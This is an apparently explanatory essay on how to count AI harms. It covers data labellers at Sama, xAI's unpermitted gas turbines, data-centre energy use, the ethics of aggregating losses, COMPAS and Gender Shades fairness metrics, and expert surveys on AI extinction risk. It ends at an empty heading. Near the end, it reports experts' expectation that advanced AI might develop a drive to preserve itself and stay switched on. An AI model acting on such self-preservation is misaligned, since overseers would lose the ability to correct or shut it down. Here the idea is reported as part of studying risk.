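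In February 2026 Sama workers told Swedish journalists that they had been labelling video from Meta's smart glasses, which showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. Meta then ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* (2026) reports that a workers' leader called this retaliation, while Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Seven months later, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) described a new campaign by the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing.

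### Gas turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. None had an air permit, because xAI and county officials treated them as temporary. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15.

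The nearest neighbourhoods include Boxtown, which formerly enslaved people founded after the Civil War and whose residents are still mostly Black. The turbines added to pollution from an oil refinery and other heavy industry already in the area, but evidence on how much they added is mixed. *Time* reported in 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers analysing satellite data had found a 79% rise around the site in peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs. Brief tests commissioned by the city that summer found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone, a main component of smog.

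The current lawsuit concerns a second plant, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which powers the larger Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. It alleges that xAI installed at least 27 turbines there without permits, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The NAACP said the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By October its lawyers put the plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons a year, plus over 400 tons of fine particles, in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). These figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, not measurements, and they don't show how much pollution any resident has breathed.

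xAI relied on Mississippi's environmental regulator, which told it in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. The US Justice Department also tried to end the suit, arguing that the government may dismiss a case that private citizens bring under the Clean Air Act. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 19 October. On 30 October she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. If it did, it could face penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for a full year of one violation. Southaven residents have brought a separate suit over noise, and Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies want the court to throw out several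 of its claims.

### Electricity and water

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of national electricity consumption. If the turbines in the NAACP's complaint ran all year at full capacity, they would generate 4.3 terawatt-hours, about 2.5% of what American data centres used in 2023.

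Data centres use much of this electricity for work other than AI, such as storing files, streaming films and processing payments. The Berkeley researchers estimated that servers with the specialised chips used for AI consumed about 40 terawatt-hours in 2023, a little under a quarter of the total for American data centres. That figure excludes the power needed to cool those servers, but includes some chips that do other work. AI's share has almost certainly grown since then, because companies have built many data centres mainly for AI.

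The same laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is about 200 litres per American, or little more than a full bath. Power plants consumed about 12 times as much to generate the data centres' electricity. If AI's share of the direct water use matched its share of the data centres' electricity, AI used about 15 billion litres directly.

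National totals like these, which make the environmental harm look modest, reveal little about the effects on people who live near a particular site. A data centre that draws on a shrinking aquifer can leave a town short of water without visibly changing the national figure. The combined selection rates for pymetrics similarly obscured the jobs in which Black applicants did badly.

### Why safety frameworks leave production out

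Company safety frameworks such as Google's cover what a model could do or help someone to do, and those abilities do not depend on whether its electricity came from a wind farm or an unpermitted turbine. Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour have no special skill in measuring air pollution, and testing a finished model would not reveal harm to the people who labelled its data, such as nightmares.

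Production harms are also, in a sense, not specific to AI. Steelworks pollute, clothing factories pay badly, and police officers and social workers see terrible things. A safety researcher can take these harms seriously and still think AI needs its own field only for dangers that other industries don't pose. Labour inspectors and environmental regulators already have legal powers that no AI laboratory has, and a framework that only repeated the Clean Air Act would add nothing.

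The first reply is that safety work itself causes some of these harms. OpenAI hired Sama to help build a filter that would protect ChatGPT's users from toxic material, and the work exposed Sama's labellers to that material. The designers of such a filter decide how many examples they need, how graphic the examples should be, and whether people or software should label them. A safety team that ignores the labellers therefore overlooks harm caused by its own decisions.

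The fact that other industries cause similar harms is also a weak reason not to count these as AI harms. Researchers count it as AI harm when a system unfairly refuses someone a loan, even though a prejudiced clerk might do the same. Whether a harm is new matters when a laboratory decides what to research, but not to the person who suffers it. If a turbine is running because AI companies need power, its fumes should be counted among the harms of AI.

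The appeal to existing law is stronger, but both cases show its limits. AFP reports that Kenya has no law specifically on data annotation. Motaung's case is still in court more than four years after it began. In Mississippi, the regulator approved the arrangement that the NAACP is challenging, and the federal government tried to stop the challenge. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. But judges in both countries have let the cases proceed. Existing law may yet provide a remedy, though for many of the workers it will come years after the injury.

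These points justify leaving turbines out of a test for dangerous capabilities, but not leaving production harms out of a general account of the harm AI does. Some safety researchers' definitions already include production harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety by harms from the "development and deployment" of AI, and labelling data is part of development. The OECD similarly lists the events at Sama in its public monitor of AI incidents, under *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), although nobody alleges that the AI in the glasses malfunctioned.

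### Training on people's work without consent

Developers have trained models on millions of books, pictures and web pages without asking the people who made them. Many writers and artists regard this as theft. Whether it harms them depends on which kind of loss is being considered.

A novelist might complain that the model will flood the market with cheap imitations. That could set back the novelist's interests, but it is a harm of use, not production, because it would not happen if the developer trained the model but never let anyone use it. Leaving the novel out of the training data would not prevent the harm, since a model trained on a million other books would compete almost as well. On the counterfactual account, then, copying the novel did the novelist almost no harm. The same is true of every other author whose book was copied, so, as with the refused loan, a large loss seems to have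 no individual cause.

The novelist might instead complain about the missing licence fee. This loss occurs in production, but under Beckers and colleagues' definition it counts as harm only if authors can reasonably expect to be paid. American courts have begun to address that question. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Under that ruling, authors could expect payment for a pirated copy but not for the training itself. A different legal rule would change this default expectation, and therefore whether the missing fee counts as harm.

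Someone who gives away their writing may lose no money when a company uses it and still object. This looks more like a wrong than a harm, as when a stranger reads a diary and puts it back. The smart glasses case is similar. According to The Next Web, workers in Nairobi could see the faces and bodies of people who often didn't know they were being filmed. If Feinberg is right that people can have interests in things beyond their own experience, the viewing may have harmed these people even if they never find out. That harm would have occurred before the model was trained on the footage.

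### What a perfectly aligned model would change

A perfectly aligned model, one that always does what its developers and users intend and never helps anyone do serious harm, would not undo the harm done in making it. The labellers would still remember the material they labelled, and Boxtown's residents would already have breathed the fumes.

A reliable model might reduce the harm done in making later models. It could label violent text, a job for which developers already partly use models, and help engineers design chips that need less electricity. But a developer would have to choose to use the model in these ways, and labellers who lost dangerous work might find nothing better, as happened to some of the Sama workers in 2022. A safer and more useful model would probably also attract more customers, so its owner might need more data centres even if each answer took less power.

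Whether alignment reduces these harms also depends on whose intentions the model follows. A model that serves its developer will help plan a power plant wherever the developer wants one, unless it counts ordinary air pollution as serious harm. A model that gives weight to everyone's interests might advise against the site, but the developer could ignore the advice. Alignment might therefore reduce some production harms, but it would not by itself prevent them. Preventing them would not make a model safe either, since a company could pay its labellers well, license every book and run on solar power, and still build a system that nobody can control.

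## Whether losses to different people may be added up

The labellers in Nairobi and the residents of Boxtown can each point to an injury of their own. An expected-loss calculation adds these injuries to everybody else's, so a large enough danger elsewhere can outweigh them. But if a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her neighbourhood, it doesn't answer her complaint by telling her that its new model has cut the total number of wrong refusals. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether losses to different people can be added.

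### David and the five

The case for adding up losses to different people starts from equality. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or five, and each stranger matters equally, five deaths seem worse than one. Parfit (1978) argues in *Innumerate Ethics* that more people count for more because each person counts for one.

Parfit was replying to John Taurek, an American philosopher who had denied the year before that numbers matter in themselves. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, describes Taurek's main example, in which David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. If someone says that five deaths are worse than one, he asks for whom they are worse, since no one would lose more than one life.

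Taurek also argued that because David may save himself, a stranger may save him too. Parfit replied that David may favour himself, but that this permission does not extend to strangers. Perhaps people may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander should not save one stranger's arm rather than another's life.

Parfit points out that one person can sensibly judge fifty minor headaches to be worse than a migraine. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty, although nobody feels all of it. Nobody feels fifty successive headaches at once either, and people still add those up. This is a good reply to the claim that such sums make no sense, but it does not show that we should always prevent the larger sum of suffering.

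A coin toss between David and the five would save three people on average instead of five. Lawlor thinks a toss can still be right when the numbers are nearly equal, as with a million people against a million and one, because giving everyone an equal chance may be worth more than one extra life.

### Jones in the transmitter room

Adding looks much worse when it sets small losses to many people against a serious loss to one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells the best-known example, which comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. If each viewer's annoyance adds something to the total, a large enough audience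 will outweigh Jones's pain. But most people think Jones should be rescued however large the audience is.

The labellers resemble Jones if their work leaves them with lasting trauma and its only benefit is that a hundred million users get slightly cleaner answers. If the filter also protects some users from serious harm, the comparison is harder because there are serious losses on both sides.

John Rawls gave the usual explanation of what goes wrong. A patient accepts pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, and utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Rawls's objection that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The patient gets healthier teeth in return for the pain, but Jones gets nothing from the football.

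The formal definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues can also give a different result from simply adding up people's losses. In their example, a hospital could kidnap a healthy man, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. If the default is that everyone stays in their present state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody.

Some utilitarians reply to Rawls that they do value each person separately. Chappell (2018) defends a version of this reply in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* and quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's objection that the worry is about what we ought to do, not about our attitudes. Lazar seems right about Jones, since regretting his pain as a distinct loss doesn't stop the shocks. But *Separate people have independent value* argues that those who oppose adding fail to value people independently. This charge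 is strong against Taurek, who holds that four extra people on one side make no difference.

Scanlon has since changed his mind. In 1998 he held that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and he compared only the strongest individual objection on each side. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says it was a mistake to rule out adding up different people's losses altogether. If one stranger is stranded on one rock and five on another, the strongest objections on each side are equal, and comparing only those ignores four people. On the revised account, anyone who objects to a principle must consider everyone else's reasons too. The lone stranger's reason for wanting rescue balances that of one of the five, but nothing balances the reasons of the other four, so the rescuer should save the five.

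On this account, Jones should still be helped, because the viewers' enjoyment is not relevant to a decision about leaving a man in agony. The company may consider their enjoyment, and how many of them there are, when it schedules routine maintenance. Scanlon concedes that he has no general account of which reasons are relevant, or of how many lesser burdens outweigh a greater one.

### Adding only comparable losses

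The position known as limited aggregation permits adding only when the losses are close enough in seriousness. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers a rule that fits both judgements, and Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out in steps:

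- Everyone who stands to gain or lose has a claim to help.
- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
- A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
- The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of claims that count, weighted by strength.

Mann (2026) argues that no number of claims to be spared a mild headache can outweigh one person's claim to be spared premature death.

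The rule can reverse its verdicts when two choices are combined. Give a death a strength of 90, a lost leg 30 and a broken finger 10, and let a claim count if it is at least a third as strong as its strongest competitor. A million broken fingers then outweigh 100 lost legs, by 10 million to 3,000, and two deaths outweigh one, by 180 to 90. Now suppose a rescuer can prevent either the million broken fingers and the two deaths, or the 100 lost legs and the one death. The broken fingers now compete with a death and are too weak to count, so the second option wins by 3,090 to 180, even though each half of it would have lost on its own. The philosopher Joe Horton raised a dilemma of this kind against limited aggregation. Hart's reply, *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, accepts that such reversals are unavoidable but denies that they are devastating. They would still be awkward for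 a regulator, whose ranking of two harms could depend on which other harms were being considered at the same time.

Limits on adding up losses support the concerns of AI ethics most where an AI system does grave harm to a few people, as when a biased model leads to a defendant's imprisonment. They can also work against those concerns, because they would stop millions of refused overdrafts from outweighing a single death, as they could if losses were simply added up.

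### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is someone a decision-maker can pick out in advance. A victim is statistical when a risk will harm somebody but nobody can say whom. People usually do more for identified victims. Whether they should depends partly on whether one judges complaints *ex ante*, by the risk each person faces beforehand, or *ex post*, by what happens to them.

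Steuwer explores the difference with a series of cases devised by the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A government can avert a disaster in two ways. If it chooses the first, Bob Johnson of Florida will certainly lose a leg. If it chooses the second, 40 million Californians will be exposed to a danger that will kill exactly one of them. Judged beforehand, Bob's complaint is the strongest, because each Californian faces a one in 40 million chance of death, and people take similar risks when they cross a road. Judged afterwards, the strongest complaint belongs to the Californian who was killed, because losing a life is worse than losing a leg.

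Steuwer thinks the answer depends on whether the victim is fixed in advance or picked by chance. In Dust, the government's release of a dust cloud would kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. That person is certain to die if the dust is released, so Steuwer gives their complaint full weight even though nobody knows who they are. In Wheel, a roulette wheel picks the victim. No particular person is certain to die before the spin, so Steuwer would let the government spin the wheel, whereas Otsuka would still sacrifice Bob's leg to prevent the spin.

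In a third case, Guns, every Californian has a separate gun pointed at them, and each gun has an independent one in 40 million chance of firing. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. People who judge complaints afterwards must decide how much weight to give a victim's complaint when there may be no victim. Steuwer suggests discounting the complaint of the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, by the chance that nobody is harmed.

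A biased lending model is like Dust because the model and the applicants' records already determine whom it will wrongly refuse, even though an auditor may know only its error rate. On Steuwer's view, those applicants therefore have full complaints. Some AI disasters could also be like Dust. If a model already had a hidden fault that was certain to kill people, the danger would be a matter of probability only because of our ignorance.

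Someone who refuses to add up losses can still take extinction very seriously. A one in 1,000 chance of human extinction gives every living person a one in 1,000 chance of death, 40,000 times the risk to each Californian. But lowering the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.999% would improve each person's chances by only one in 100,000, even though it would save 80,000 people in expectation. The woman whom the bank refused might reasonably prefer the mortgage to that improvement. Comparing complaints beforehand can therefore justify great efforts to remove a large risk, but not serious sacrifices by a few people for a tiny reduction.

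### People who would not otherwise have existed

Future people create another difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Harman's radioactive waste policy is one example, since it also changes who is born. If lax AI rules led to constant surveillance a century later, the people living under it might never have been born under stricter rules. As long as their lives were worth living, the lax rules would not have made them worse off, yet adopting those rules seems wrong.

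Parfit responded by comparing outcomes, which does not require anyone to have lost anything. He held that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. Someone who still wants to identify a victim can adopt a non-comparative account of harm such as Shiffrin's, on which constant surveillance may be a harmful condition even for people who could not have existed without it.

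Under both of these accounts, extinction would not harm the people it prevented from being born, because they would never be in any condition. Bostrom's argument from future lives therefore has to rest on lost value rather than on harm to those people. On his figures, people now alive account for less than a millionth of the expected loss.

Scanlon's theory excludes the rest, because it requires every objection to come from an individual. But Scanlon also thinks there are moral reasons outside his theory, such as the suffering of animals. Someone could accept his account of what people owe each other and still think it would be terrible for human history to end.

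### Giving more weight to the worst off

A weighted sum is a middle position between simply adding up losses and refusing to add them. Prioritarians, for example, give a loss more weight the worse off the person already is. Bristow and colleagues attribute either prioritarianism or egalitarianism to AI ethics.

Parfit suspected that concern for the worst off explains much of the resistance to adding up different people's losses. It may seem right to save one person from blindness rather than any number from arthritis. Helping the one seems less clearly right if that person already has arthritis and the others are already blind. The harms at stake are the same, but anyone left without help would now be equally badly off, with both conditions.

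In the following example, a death counts as a loss of 50 units of well-being. Losses to badly off people, who are assumed to make up a tenth of the world's population, are multiplied by 3.

| Danger | Loss per person | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 badly off people | 4 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| A savings app overcharges 10,000 comfortable people | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
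| A system has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people | 50 | 400 million | 480 million |

Weighting moves the hiring tool above the savings app, as an AI ethics researcher would probably want. The third system, which risks extinction, still ranks far above both. A heavier weight would not change that, because 800 million badly off people are among those who would die. The hiring tool would outrank the third system only if the chance of extinction were below one in 100 million on a plain sum, or below one in 40 million with the weights.

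Priority also applies to people who might never exist, because it concerns how well each life goes and requires no comparison between people. Equality seems to require two people to compare, and Otsuka argues that egalitarians therefore cannot explain a common intuition about two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. According to *Why it Matters That Some are Worse Off Than Those Who Could* (2026), from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, David O'Brien disagrees because he thinks egalitarians object to arbitrary inequality, not only to inequality between people alive at the same time.

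Some people who agree with Rawls still object to giving extra weight to the losses of the worse off. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that prioritarians fail to respect the distinction between persons in much the same ways as utilitarians do. Even if Jones's pain counted three times over, the combined losses of a large enough audience would still outweigh it.

### "AI safety on whose terms?"

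Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, took up the political side of the dispute in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023), which opposed a narrowly technical approach. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they wanted research that treats AI as part of wider social systems. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes their warning that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. At a later workshop described by Stanford HAI (2024), Lazar said that setting goals such as "safety" requires both technical work and an understanding of incentives and power.

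In every sum of losses, somebody decides which losses to include, how to measure them and what probabilities to use, and that person is seldom a data labeller or a rejected rental applicant. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics suspect elites focus on extinction because it is the one harm from AI likely to reach them.

Safety researchers have a good reply to the accusation about motives. Extinction would kill the residents of Boxtown along with everyone else, so poor people have as much reason as rich people to want to prevent it, whatever first drew attention to the danger. Some compare working only on algorithmic bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. But the reply about motives does not address who should decide what precautions to take. If governments monitored everyone's computers to guard against catastrophe, the burden might fall mostly on people whom the police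 already watch closely. Those people could want protection from extinction and still demand a say in how to provide it.

Others would rather keep the two projects apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) quotes a November 2023 speech in which the US vice president, Kamala Harris, listed threats to humanity as a whole alongside threats to "our most vulnerable populations". A list like this doesn't show which threats to address first when there isn't enough money for both.

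### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Two people who both add up losses may disagree only because one puts the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 and the other at one in a billion. This disagreement is factual, even if it is hard to resolve. Researchers can also investigate how many people a hiring tool wrongly rejects, how badly off those people were beforehand, and whether a safety project lowers the risk of extinction.

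Evidence can't show whether enough headaches outweigh a death, whether a poor person's loss should count three times or ten times as much, or whether it matters that possible people never get to live. Surveys can show what most people think about Jones, the mortgage, or the one in 100,000 improvement in everyone's chance of survival, but the majority could be wrong. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about which option to choose, because one compares the totals and the other compares what each person stands to lose.

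## Measuring harm: gaps between groups or probabilities of disaster

Researchers need numbers to compare total harm or what each person stands to lose. AI ethics researchers usually use disparity metrics, such as the difference between two groups' error rates, while safety researchers mostly estimate the probability of a disaster. A regulator using only disparity metrics could approve a system that a regulator using only expected loss would reject, and vice versa.

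### COMPAS in Broward County

Much of the research on disparity metrics began with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Broward County in Florida used its scores mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained defendants' scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them the police had arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats 5 and above as "higher risk".

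| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. These are its false positive rates. Its false negative rates, the proportions of defendants with a new arrest whom it had rated low risk, were 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

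Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, objected in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, that these error rates ignore how often each group reoffends. It preferred two other tests. Accuracy equity requires the scores to be equally good in both groups at ranking people who reoffend above people who don't. Predictive parity requires a higher-risk rating to be right equally often in both groups. By ProPublica's figures, COMPAS comes close to passing both. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it ranked the pair correctly about 62% of the time in each group. Its higher-risk ratings were right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

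Both sides could calculate their figures correctly from the same table because they were asking different questions. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely COMPAS is to rate them as dangerous anyway, while a judge looking at a higher-risk rating wants to know how likely it is to be right.

### The impossibility result

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot give both the defendant and the judge equal treatment across groups. The proof is one equation:

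FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- *p* is the base rate, the proportion of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the proportion of people rated higher risk who do reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, the program flags 60% of the 500 people who will reoffend, or 300. Those 300 make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are among the 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%.

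In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, the program flags 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend and 120 of the 700 who will not, or about 17%. Of the people it flags, 60% will reoffend. The program meets Northpointe's standard of predictive parity, yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

Apart from trivial cases, such as a program that flags nobody, the gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores at about the same time.

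In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black ones, the white false positive rate would have been 27% according to the equation. About 17 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates would have remained. This supports Northpointe's claim that different base rates explain much of the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmless to the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated higher risk.

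The base rates are open to doubt. ProPublica counted arrests, not crimes, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference between the groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had also kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample by mistake, which raised the overall base rate from about 36% to 45%. This error distorts PPV but has little effect on the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend.

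A court can equalize false positive rates without helping anyone. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, it could flag more people in the second group until that group's false positive rate also reached 40%. The program would then wrongly flag 280 people in the second group instead of 120, and members of the first group would be no better off. To lower the first group's rate without missing more reoffenders, the court would need a more accurate program.

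### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as men or women. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the programs were right 88% to 94% of the time. Each misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 21% for Microsoft and about 35% for both IBM and Face++.

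When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the three companies named in the original study to improve, although five companies are too few to be sure.

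Here a disparity metric worked as its supporters hope. It revealed a problem that the overall accuracy had hidden, and the companies could fix it without making the software worse for anyone else. But comparing error rates would not reveal that better software for analysing faces can also make surveillance more effective, including of darker-skinned women.

### What a gap leaves out

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who helped write a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the field relies too heavily on comparisons between groups. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), he asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still jail people for crimes they had not committed, based on scores that defendants can hardly understand or challenge. These objections apply to the treatment of every defendant, so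 they would remain even if error rates were equal across groups.

Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview program gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If such a program scores candidates almost at random, it may show no gap between groups, but Narayanan thinks it still harms candidates by making them perform for a machine to get work. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer people, which an audit of any single tool would miss.

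Narayanan would keep the metrics, but he treats a gap as a sign that there may be discrimination in the wider system, not as something to eliminate for its own sake. He thinks much of the remedy lies in other measures, such as a right to appeal. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from faulty data and with no chance to appeal. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

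A review of the research supports part of this criticism. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers, most published before autumn 2023, and sorted them by the five kinds of harm that Shelby and colleagues had set out earlier. Of these measures, 29% covered interpersonal harm, 26% societal harm, 25% allocative harm, 13% representational harm and 7% poorer quality of service.

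Coverage within each kind of harm is patchy, though the balance across kinds looks fairly even. Most measures of interpersonal harm concern privacy or influence over users, and none concerns violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking. The measures of societal harm cover only poor understanding of AI systems and damage to the environment, leaving out political, cultural and economic damage.

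Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers traced a measurement of one component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm that users experienced. For example, one common measure counts offensive phrases in a model's output but doesn't record whether anyone read them or what happened next. In most cases, then, these numbers measure a hazard. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit standard for judging the result, so a developer who calculates one of the others may not know whether the result is acceptable.

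### Asking experts about catastrophe

Researchers have no past cases of human extinction to count, so they ask people what they expect. The largest survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers several such questions. One asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

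Critics suspect that the questions influenced the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing a survey around extinction inflates extreme outcomes and distracts from harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions got similar answers, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth, which shows that the precise wording mattered little. But all four questions were about outcomes like extinction, so raising the subject may still have made people take it more seriously.

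Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023. Individual experts differ even more. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, puts it near zero. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported another estimate from inside a leading company. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters, which makes such figures hard to compare.

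Newer studies cover nearer and better-defined events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks. They gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

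These results are less alarming than they sound beside the 5% for extinction, because the experts were judging much smaller disasters. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimates may also be too high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but experts who consider them one at a time may not notice the combined probability their answers imply.

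Asking language models does not avoid the problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey's question. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements, because they probably reflect training data that include the published surveys.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and expected future systems to have no goals of their own. They thought people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and considered warnings of catastrophe overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

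The experts who worried least also knew the least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Explaining such ideas might help the debate, as Field suggests, but the correlation doesn't show that learning about them makes people worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about them. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers.

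The clusters also hide some agreement. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks a risk is overstated may still want researchers to work on it.

### Forecasting tournaments

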